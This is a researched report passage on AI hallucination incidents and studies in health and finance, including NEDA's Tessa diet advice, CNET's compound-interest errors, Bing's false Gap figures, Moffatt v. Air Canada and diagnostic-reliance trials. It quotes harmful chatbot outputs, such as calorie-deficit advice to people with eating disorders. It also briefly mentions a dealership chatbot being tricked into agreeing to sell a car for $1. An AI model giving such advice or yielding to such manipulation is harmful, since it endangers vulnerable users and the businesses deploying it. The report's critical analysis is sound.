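In May 2023, news broke that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, which had served nearly 70,000 people the year before (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tested NEDA's chatbot, Tessa. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories (Michigan Public, 2023, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*). Maxwell said that Tessa gave such advice even after she disclosed her eating disorder, and that it suggested measuring her body fat with calipers (Gizmodo, *Eating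 Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*).

A NEDA vice-president called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted the comment after seeing screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice when she tried Tessa herself. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

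Losing one or two pounds a week is a common target for people who need to lose weight for their health. *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023) reports that doctors considered this target inappropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. The chatbot's guidance was ordinary diet advice and therefore not a hallucination in the strict sense, but it could make the people who received it seriously ill.

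#### Whether Tessa was still a scripted program

NEDA first blamed outside interference. In Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, it said that Tessa "was hacked" and that NEDA's arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*.

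Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the research team, read Maxwell's screenshots and thought somebody might have switched on "some ChatGPT-like functionality", according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, initially told The Wall Street Journal only that some of the company's chatbots used generative AI. He later confirmed that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had given Tessa a question-and-answer feature that could write new replies.

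Tessa almost certainly had generative features by May 2023, since Rauws had little reason to invent a claim that made his own company look responsible. Whether NEDA had agreed to them is still disputed. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change, while Thompson said nobody had told NEDA and that it would have refused. According to Futurism, Rauws also defended the upgraded program, saying that it had performed well "in most cases" and had told users to consult their healthcare provider.

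Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was never truly rule-based because its original version already contained an AI algorithm. They cite the reply about "great qualities", but that reply was scripted, and Chan and colleagues used the algorithm to help fix it. Software that selects from prepared sentences can pick an unsuitable one, but it cannot generate a calorie target that isn't already in its script.

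Scripted text may still have caused one earlier problem. In October 2022 NEDA passed on a complaint from the head of another eating disorders organisation, whom Tessa had told to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said the line came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. The complaint undermines Thompson's statement that about 5,200 people had used Tessa without complaint before the last weekend of May.

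#### How often it happened, and to whom

Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that weekend, a rate of 0.1%. That rate understates how often the fault would have affected users who asked about weight. Each conversation contains many messages, most of them probably on other subjects, and a single reply from Tessa could do harm. Traffic had also risen sharply after the news about the helpline, so many users may have been testing the chatbot instead of looking for help.

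Maxwell and Conason were both checking the tool, so their conversations are test findings. The incident as a whole is a near miss, because the program was open to people at risk of eating disorders and NEDA withdrew it before anyone documented an injury. Nobody has established who received the other messages.

### What happens when the public asks for medical advice

These incidents can't show how often a chatbot helps or misleads patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

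The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
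| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the chatbots did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

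Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

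The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot advised someone in Britain to call part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model discussed. The Swiss patient had likewise asked only whether visual disturbances were possible. A chatbot can compensate by asking about other symptoms, but the person must then answer accurately and act on the advice.

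The participants were acting out written scenarios, so they were not frightened or in pain, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. The experiment used models from 2024, so it is good evidence about chatbots from the period of these incidents but weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The best medical AI of 2026 performs far better on difficult diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors. MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests step by step before giving a diagnosis. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October.

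The Korean article *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"; Park, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Park also notes the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's.

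Even a fairer comparison with specialists would not show what happens when patients ask AI for advice on their own. MAI-DxO chooses the questions and can request test results, while a patient at home decides what to mention and usually has no results to give. In the Swiss and bromide cases, the dangerous decisions were whether to go to hospital and what to put on food, rather than diagnoses.

Simulations are a poor guide to such decisions. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the participants, the models got better results than real people did. The models' scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. The Microsoft study was also a simulation and "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real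 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but clinicians there can question an answer before anyone acts on it.

### Newer chatbots for patients

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

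The same paper cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. The test used written scenarios and involved no patients, but it shows that a 2026 product still misjudged urgency.

*CARE-Bench* suggests that a chatbot should often ask a short question before answering at length. If someone writes only that they feel dizzy, the cause could be a skipped meal or a stroke. Someone who also has weakness on one side of the body would need an ambulance, while someone who recovers quickly after eating and has no warning signs might need only simple self-care.

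Chatbots may be safer when they help someone prepare for an appointment than when they help them decide whether to make one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions designed to help people prepare for a medical visit. Clinicians rated all three similarly high for safety, and people who used the specialised versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Participants answered a survey immediately after the conversation, so their answers do not show whether the appointments went better.

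## Wrong figures and wrong answers in financial services

In early 2023, editors at a news site approved elementary mistakes about interest, and days passed before anyone pointed out that Microsoft had demonstrated its new search engine with false profit figures. These errors should have been easier to expose than bad medical advice, because anyone can redo the sum or check the company's accounts. Chatbots also gave wrong answers about taxes and refunds, but the only customer with a documented loss was an airline passenger.

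### CNET's guide to compound interest

CNET, an American technology news site, began publishing articles written with an "internally designed AI engine" in November 2022. By late January it had published 77, about 1% of its output over that time, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. They were basic guides for its personal finance section, with titles such as "How to Close A Bank Account". CNET said the engine was not ChatGPT but did not identify the model. The articles carried the byline "CNET Money Staff", and only a description behind that byline disclosed the use of AI.

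After other journalists noticed the articles, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, published a defence of the project and highlighted some of its work, including an article explaining compound interest. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) quotes that article's main example, in which a reader deposits $10,000 at 3% interest, compounding annually. According to the article, the reader would "earn $10,300 at the end of the first year".

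The reader would earn $300. Just above the example, the article gave a formula for calculating compound interest, which in standard notation is:

final balance = deposit × (1 + *r* ÷ *n*)^(*n* × *t*)

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate, *n* is the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and *t* is the number of years. With *r* = 0.03 and *n* = *t* = 1, the balance is $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. Subtracting the deposit leaves $300 in interest. The article left out that step, so the earnings it reported were about 34 times the correct amount. An editor may have missed the error because every number in the example is correct and only the word "earn" is wrong.

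Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* lists five errors that CNET corrected in this article. A second example repeated the mistake about earnings. A passage on car loans claimed that someone who borrows $25,000 at 4% will "pay a flat $1,000 in interest per year", but borrowers usually pay interest only on what they still owe. With equal monthly payments over five years, the interest would fall from about $916 in the first year to about $118 in the last, and would total about $2,625 rather than the $5,000 the article implied. Futurism noted that the passage also obscured how repaying a loan early saves interest.

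The remaining errors would have cost a reader less. The article claimed that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that locks in money for a fixed term, compounds only once. Futurism found one bank that compounded daily and another that compounded monthly. On $10,000 at 3%, daily compounding earns less than $5 more in a year than compounding once. The article also confused APR, a yearly rate that ignores compounding, with APY, which includes it.

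Nobody has documented a reader losing money by following the article, so this was a near miss. But Futurism pointed out that the people most likely to read such a basic guide know too little about finance to spot its mistakes.

### Why the editors missed the errors

Guglielmo said that an editor with expertise in the subject had reviewed and fact-checked every AI-drafted article at CNET. Editors also wrote the outlines, then expanded and corrected the drafts.

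Futurism compared these editors to the safety drivers in self-driving cars, who tend to lose focus when they have nothing to do, an example of automation bias. Gizmodo suggested instead that machine-written text is harder to edit. An editor can usually assume that a human writer has tried to be accurate, but has to check every phrase of an AI draft.

A report by The Verge, quoted in Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers*, supports Gizmodo's explanation. According to The Verge, the company had found that the AI wrote faster than its staff, but its drafts took much longer to edit and tended to include plausible sentences that were wrong. Gizmodo reported that CNET still published up to 12 of these articles in a single day. If the company already knew how long editing took, its mistake was to publish articles faster than its editors could check them.

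After Futurism reported the errors, CNET audited the whole series. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 of the 77 articles (53%) were corrected. This is not a hallucination rate, because some corrections dealt with incomplete company names, vague wording or phrases that resembled other people's writing. Guglielmo said that only a "small number" of articles needed substantial correction, without saying how many. Without a similar audit of articles by human writers, readers also cannot tell how many more mistakes the AI made than they did.

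CNET paused the tool in January 2023. Guglielmo said CNET would resume using it once she was confident that the tool and the editing process would prevent "both human and AI errors".

### Bing's summary of Gap's results

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI technology to answer questions. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, asked it for the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly results of Gap, the clothing company. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, later compared the answer with Gap's report in a dkb.blog post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023).

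Many of the figures come in two versions. Gap Inc. (2022) reported an operating profit of $186 million, which included a gain of $83 million from selling a British distribution centre and a loss of $53 million on its Yeezy Gap line. Removing both gives an "adjusted" profit of $156 million, or 3.9% of the quarter's $4.04 billion in sales. The table compares Bing's summary with the report:

| Item | Bing | Gap's report |
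| --- | --- | --- |
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | The same |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales forecast | Growth in the "low double digits" for the full year | A fall in the "mid-single digits" for the fourth quarter |

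Bing gave a real figure for gross margin but mislabeled it. The operating margin and earnings per share it gave appear nowhere in Gap's report. An adjusted operating margin of 5.9% would have required an operating profit of about $238 million, roughly 50% more than Gap made, while the earnings per share figure was about 40% too low. An investor relying on the summary would have overestimated Gap's operating profitability and underestimated its earnings.

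The forecast is the most serious error because it predicts growth where Gap expected a fall in sales. Bing's figure was for the full year and Gap's was only for the fourth quarter, so the two are not strictly comparable. But with sales up 2% in the third quarter and a fall expected in the fourth, growth of more than 10% for the year was hardly possible. Bing also listed yearly forecasts for operating margin and earnings per share that are not in the report. Brereton acknowledged that these could have come from another document.

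Brereton also made a mistake when he objected to Bing's statement that Gap's merchandise margin fell by 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points). He said the adjusted fall was 480, but Gap gives 370 as the adjusted figure and 480 as the unadjusted one. People as well as software can confuse two versions of the same number in a report.

Bing then compared Gap with a rival, Lululemon, and got several of Lululemon's figures wrong too. It gave earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00, and gross margin as 58.7% instead of 55.9%.

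Bing made similar errors outside the demonstration, when CNN asked it about the fourth-quarter results of Meta, Facebook's owner. Kelly reports in *Microsoft's Bing AI demo called out for several errors* that Bing began its answer with "according to the press release" and then gave revenue of $34.12 billion, when the real figure was $32.17 billion. It also said revenue had risen when it had fallen. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period and that feedback would help it improve the system.

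Bing searched for documents before answering, so it could have copied the right numbers, but it misstated its source. Magesh and colleagues later found similar errors in legal research tools. Researchers and journalists found Bing's errors by checking its answers, and no investor is known to have traded on them, so the errors are test findings.

### The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value

Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023 after Reuters reported an error in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. When asked what discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old, Bard answered that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken them in 2004.

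Google also presented its AI that day, and journalists disagreed about what caused the fall. The Reuters story, republished by The EastAfrican as *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), mentions both the error and an event that "failed to dazzle". CNBC's headline, *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023), mentions only the event. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, attributes the loss to "a single mistake".

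Gordon's version is the least convincing, though it is the most memorable. A wrong fact about a telescope does not affect Alphabet's income. It could matter to investors only as a sign that Google had rushed its product and was falling behind Microsoft, and a disappointing presentation would have given the same impression. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Reuters, said that Google had been scrambling to catch up and that the haste led to the mistake.

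Microsoft's experience is also evidence against a simple link between errors and share prices. Bing's mistakes were more numerous than Google's and concerned company accounts, yet Kelly reports that Microsoft's shares were "essentially flat" on the Tuesday after its demonstration, as news of the mistakes spread. The comparison is imperfect because investors already thought Microsoft was ahead, and Google's error had already made them aware of the problem. Still, Microsoft's shares should have fallen at least somewhat if false answers alone could erase $100 billion in market value.

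Even if the error caused the entire fall, the $100 billion should not be added to the losses of people who relied on a false answer. No shareholder acted on a belief in Bard's claim. The shares fell when investors learned that the claim was false, so the loss reflected damage to Alphabet's reputation.

### Two tax assistants

For the 2024 tax season, the American tax software companies Intuit and H&R Block offered AI assistants to people preparing their own returns. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tested both with help from Beverly Goodman, a tax manager. Steinhardt (2024) reports in *Tech Columnist*, an article for New York's society of accountants, that the assistants were unhelpful or wrong as much as half of the time.

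Fowler asked both chatbots where his daughter should file taxes if she went to college in another state. TurboTax's Intuit Assist gave irrelevant advice about tax credits and extensions. H&R Block's AI Tax Assist answered that she must file in both states, but she would have to file in the other state only if she had earned income there. Only H&R Block's answer is a hallucination, although Fowler counted both as failures in his total.

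Intuit Assist combined generative AI with Intuit's older help system and searched the older system first. Intuit changed this after Fowler asked why the answers were so poor. When he repeated the test, he got many more correct answers, but a quarter of the responses were still irrelevant. H&R Block's assistant used Microsoft's technology to draw answers from the company's own tax institute. It stayed closer to the subject than Intuit Assist but was more likely to invent an answer.

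Steinhardt reports these results as shares but does not give the number of questions. This matters most for the retest, because "a quarter" could mean one answer in four or ten in forty, and a test of four questions would be very weak evidence. The test shows that both products gave poor answers to ordinary questions, but it does not measure how often customers received such answers.

H&R Block replied that Fowler's questions lacked "specificity and clarity". Its tax specialists got more accurate responses with different wording. The questions may have been too vague, but a person who knew which details mattered would have less need of an assistant. The company also pointed to a notice above the question box that tells people to confirm the answers. Intuit said it had not found a significant number of people having problems with its tool.

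Both companies guarantee the accuracy of a customer's final return, and they told Fowler they would also help anyone who faced an audit after following the AI's bad advice. These commitments protect customers who underpay their tax, but they may not help someone who files an unnecessary second return. That person loses time and perhaps a filing fee, and a tax office has little reason to audit them. These findings come from tests, neither of which involved a taxpayer who filed a wrong return because of an assistant.

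### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had "already travelled" could claim the discount by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which did not allow claims after travel.

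According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the discount on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Moffatt did not accept the airline's offer of a $200 coupon and took the claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

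Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

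Rivers found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care to give a customer accurate information. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute. The airline's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it did not submit them.

Rivers awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. He calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. He made two arithmetic mistakes. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. He also put the cost of the discounted flight to Toronto at $474.23, although the fare, charges and tax he listed come to $464.23. By his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, or $20 more.

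*Moffatt* is a documented case of harm from a chatbot, but it involved an airline, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. According to the decision, Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots chose from prewritten answers. An outdated scripted answer would explain the error as well as a hallucination would. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* nonetheless includes the case among incidents that have made companies wary of generative AI.

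Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. The same reasoning would apply to a language model, so the type of system hardly matters to a customer. However, *Moffatt* is weak evidence about hallucinations.

### FinanceBench in 2023

In 2023, Patronus AI, a company that tests language models, released FinanceBench, an early and widely used test of how well models answer questions about companies' accounts. It contains about 10,000 questions about the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers tested models on a sample of 150.

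Some questions ask for a single figure or ratio, and others require judgement, such as those asking what drove a change in profit margins. The reports for these 150 questions average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), which used the same sample to test a newer search system.

Fortune (2023) gives the results for two models that searched a database of the reports before answering. The last two columns follow from its counts:

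| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share right when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 | 59% |
| Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 | 22% |

The headline result was that GPT-4 Turbo failed on 81% of the questions, but most of those failures were refusals, which take up an analyst's time without giving them a false number. Llama 2 would tie with GPT-4 Turbo in a ranking by correct answers alone, but it gave more than five times as many wrong answers. By Artificial Analysis's measure, which leaves out right answers, GPT-4 Turbo's hallucination rate was 17% and Llama 2's was 86%.

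GPT-4 Turbo did far better when the researchers put almost the entire report into its prompt, answering 79% of questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Language models are a poor choice for answering financial questions, study says*. This suggests that its main weakness was finding the right passage. But it still gave a wrong answer or none to roughly a fifth of the questions, a rate Patronus AI's co-founder Anand Kannappan considered unacceptable for automated use.

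### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

A public test becomes less useful as models improve, and models may have seen its questions and answers in training. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) addressed the second problem by using company documents published in 2024 or later, after most models' training data ended. Financial professionals wrote 537 questions, most of which required several documents to answer, and a second expert checked each answer.

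Other studies examine the kinds of error models make. *FAITH* (2025) uses the annual reports of large American companies to test whether a model can find, calculate and present figures from a given document. *Fin-RATE* (2026) covers SEC filings and distinguishes four types of hallucination: false numbers or categories, false attributes of a company, unsupported comparisons between companies, and unsupported trends. Bing's summary of Gap's results contained at least two of these types. The earnings of $0.42 were a false number, and the forecast growth was an unsupported trend. Checking a trend takes longer than checking a number because the reader has to compare several periods.

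*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have largely mastered the simple task of extracting figures from filings. Its test, published in August 2026, has 220 questions of the kind investment analysts ask. An easy one is how many people US Steel employs. For a hard one, the model must identify a new partner of Nike and then trace that partner's share of revenue through several companies' filings.

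For each question, experts wrote an average of 52 criteria, such as a fact that a good answer must contain. Three AI judges decided whether each answer met them. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria, the best result for a model running on openly available software. The open-weight Kimi K3 met 46.4%. A system made by Samaya AI, the company behind the test, came first with 56.0%. The company had an interest in that result, but it has published the questions and grading code so that others can repeat the test.

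The test measures completeness as well as accuracy. An answer can miss a criterion by leaving something out, so a report with no false statements could still get a low score. A score of 49.2% therefore does not mean that half of what the model wrote was false, and these scores cannot be compared with FinanceBench's 81% failure rate.

Zhang and colleagues found one behaviour that resembles fabrication. Some models used web addresses recalled from training instead of searching for a source, and these addresses were wrong significantly more often. A wrong address usually fails to open, so the model or its user finds out at once, but a wrong profit figure produces no such error.

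### Why so few losses are on record

None of these incidents involves a customer of a bank, broker or insurer losing money because a language model invented or misstated something. This may be because financial companies rarely used such models to communicate directly with customers in these years. PYMNTS reported that, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, many companies were using generative AI to help staff look up policies and product information, but not to talk directly with customers. This gives an employee who knows the product a chance to catch mistakes.

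The report covers customer service in general, not banks in particular. Some of its sources sell AI products and benefit from presenting careful deployment as worth paying for. But the incidents it describes would make any company cautious. The British parcel company DPD took down a chatbot that swore at a customer. A Chevrolet dealership in California removed its chatbot after a man tricked it into agreeing to sell a $70,000 car for $1. Neither incident was a hallucination, and the dealership refused to honour the deal.

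Private compensation could also keep losses out of the public record. If Air Canada had refunded Moffatt about $650 when it received the screenshot of his chat, there would have been no decision to publish. A bank could settle a complaint about a mistaken fee in the same way, and the tax companies' guarantees allow them to deal with errors privately. This is not evidence that banks made such payments.

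Many losses would be difficult to trace even without a settlement. Unlike a court filing, a conversation with a financial chatbot is private, and the customer may not keep a copy. Some customers would never know they had lost anything. A borrower who believed CNET's account of car loans would have less reason to repay early, and could pay hundreds of dollars in extra interest without connecting it to the article. An investor who bought shares because of a false earnings figure would struggle to separate the effect of that mistake from everything else that moved the price.

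These explanations could be tested against the companies' chat logs and complaint files, which should contain few serious errors if caution explains the shortage of cases, and many if private payments and untraceable losses explain it. Intuit's statement that few users had problems with its assistant weakly supports the first explanation, but the company is describing its own product, and a taxpayer who never discovered a wrong answer would not have reported it.

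## What the incidents have in common

The false outputs reached courts, clinics and customers by different routes, but in all fourteen incidents below, the person who should have checked the output did not find and correct the error in time.

| Incident | Who used the tool | Kind of error | Who should have checked | Who caught it | Who bore the loss | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
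| *Mata* | A lawyer | Fabrication | Two lawyers | Opposing lawyers | The airline, the court and the penalised lawyers | Documented harm |
| *Zhang* | A lawyer | Fabrication | The same lawyer | Opposing lawyers | The mother, then the lawyer, in costs | Documented harm |
| *Kruse* | Apparently a hired "consultant" | Fabrication | The consultant and the litigant | Opposing lawyers | The opponent, then the litigant | Documented harm |
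| *Harber* | Not established | Fabrication | The taxpayer and her source | The tax authority and the tribunal | The public | Documented harm |
| *Kohls* | An expert witness | Fabrication | The expert and the state's lawyers | Opposing lawyers | The state, which lost its evidence | Documented harm |
| *Cohen* | A client | Fabrication | His lawyer | His second lawyer | No documented loss | Near miss |
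| Nabla's scribe | Clinicians | Invented sentences, found in Whisper | The clinician signing the note | Researchers testing Whisper | No patient identified | Test finding |
| Swiss stroke warning | A patient | Misleading omission and a false explanation | The patient | Hospital doctors | The patient | Documented harm, mild |
| Bromide poisoning | A patient | Unknown, as no chat log survives | The patient | Hospital doctors | The patient | Documented harm, weak on the chatbot's part |
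| Tessa | Website visitors | Unsuitable diet advice | The charity and its software supplier | A consultant testing it | No documented loss | Near miss |
| CNET | A publisher | False financial explanations | Its editors | Other journalists | No documented loss | Near miss |
| Bing and Gap | Microsoft | Misstatement of a source | Microsoft | An independent researcher | No documented loss | Test finding |
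| Tax assistants | A columnist | False and irrelevant answers | The companies, then the customer | The columnist and a tax manager | No documented loss | Test finding |
| *Moffatt* | An airline customer | False refund policy, perhaps not from a language model | The airline | The customer, after flying | The customer, then the airline | Documented harm |

Part of the pattern comes from how incidents become known. If a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, there is no incident to record. Zachariah Crabill discovered his own false citations, but he is in the disciplinary record because he then hid them.

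The same caution applies to anything else the incidents share. A feature common among failures may not have caused them, since many people use chatbots outside their field and ignore the warnings without coming to harm. Experiments are better at showing causes, and researchers have run several with doctors.

### Output that looks like professional work

Most of the false outputs looked like competent work. The invented cases had volume and page numbers, CNET's article gave the correct formula for compound interest, and Bing reported Gap's margins to a tenth of a percentage point.

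Some of the AI output did not look competent. The muddled *Varghese* opinion and the placeholder case names in Jonathan Karlen's brief got into court because nobody on the filing side read them carefully. The Swiss patient, by contrast, trusted ChatGPT because he found its answer easier to understand than what his doctors told him.

Researchers have studied citations more directly than the other features that make a text look professional. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before responding. The physicians judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, and could then change their own answers. The researchers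 planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from CORA itself.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions where the physician and CORA started out on opposite sides of the right answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
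| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who were already wavering may have read the source more generously, so the citation may not have caused every change of mind.

Trusting a supported answer was also sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating it found that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. A lawyer or doctor who learns from experience that cited answers are usually right will therefore be least careful with cited answers, including wrong ones.

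### Users outside their expertise

Steven Schwartz had practised only in state courts when he researched an international treaty for a federal case. As far as the record shows, Felicity Harber, Jake Moffatt and the two patients had no professional training in the subjects they asked about.

Jeff Hancock is the obvious exception, because he studies deception and technology. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University that develops AI for healthcare, is another. He told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool had put an invented reference into one of his papers. He had been using such tools to polish grammar and formatting, and the journal noticed the reference after he had missed it.

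Expertise seems to help people resist wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

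The radiologists mistakenly believed that the suggestions came from an AI product, and no language model was involved. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes people defer even more, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Asking the model, and ignoring the warning

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and accepted its answer that it was. This is the best-known detail of the best-known incident, but it is not a shared feature, because none of the other thirteen incidents is known to include anything like it.

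Warnings in small print are more common. CNET disclosed its use of AI in a note that readers had to open from the byline, and OpenAI tells people in its terms of use not to rely on the output in place of professional advice. But several warnings were easy to see. ChatGPT told the Swiss patient to inform his doctor, H&R Block put its notice above the question box, and Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct policy.

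More thorough warnings do not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

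Doctors who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap includes both doctors who were misled and doctors who only missed out on good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have such a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. Errors in half of the cases are also far more than a doctor would normally meet, which could make doctors more suspicious or give them more chances to go wrong.

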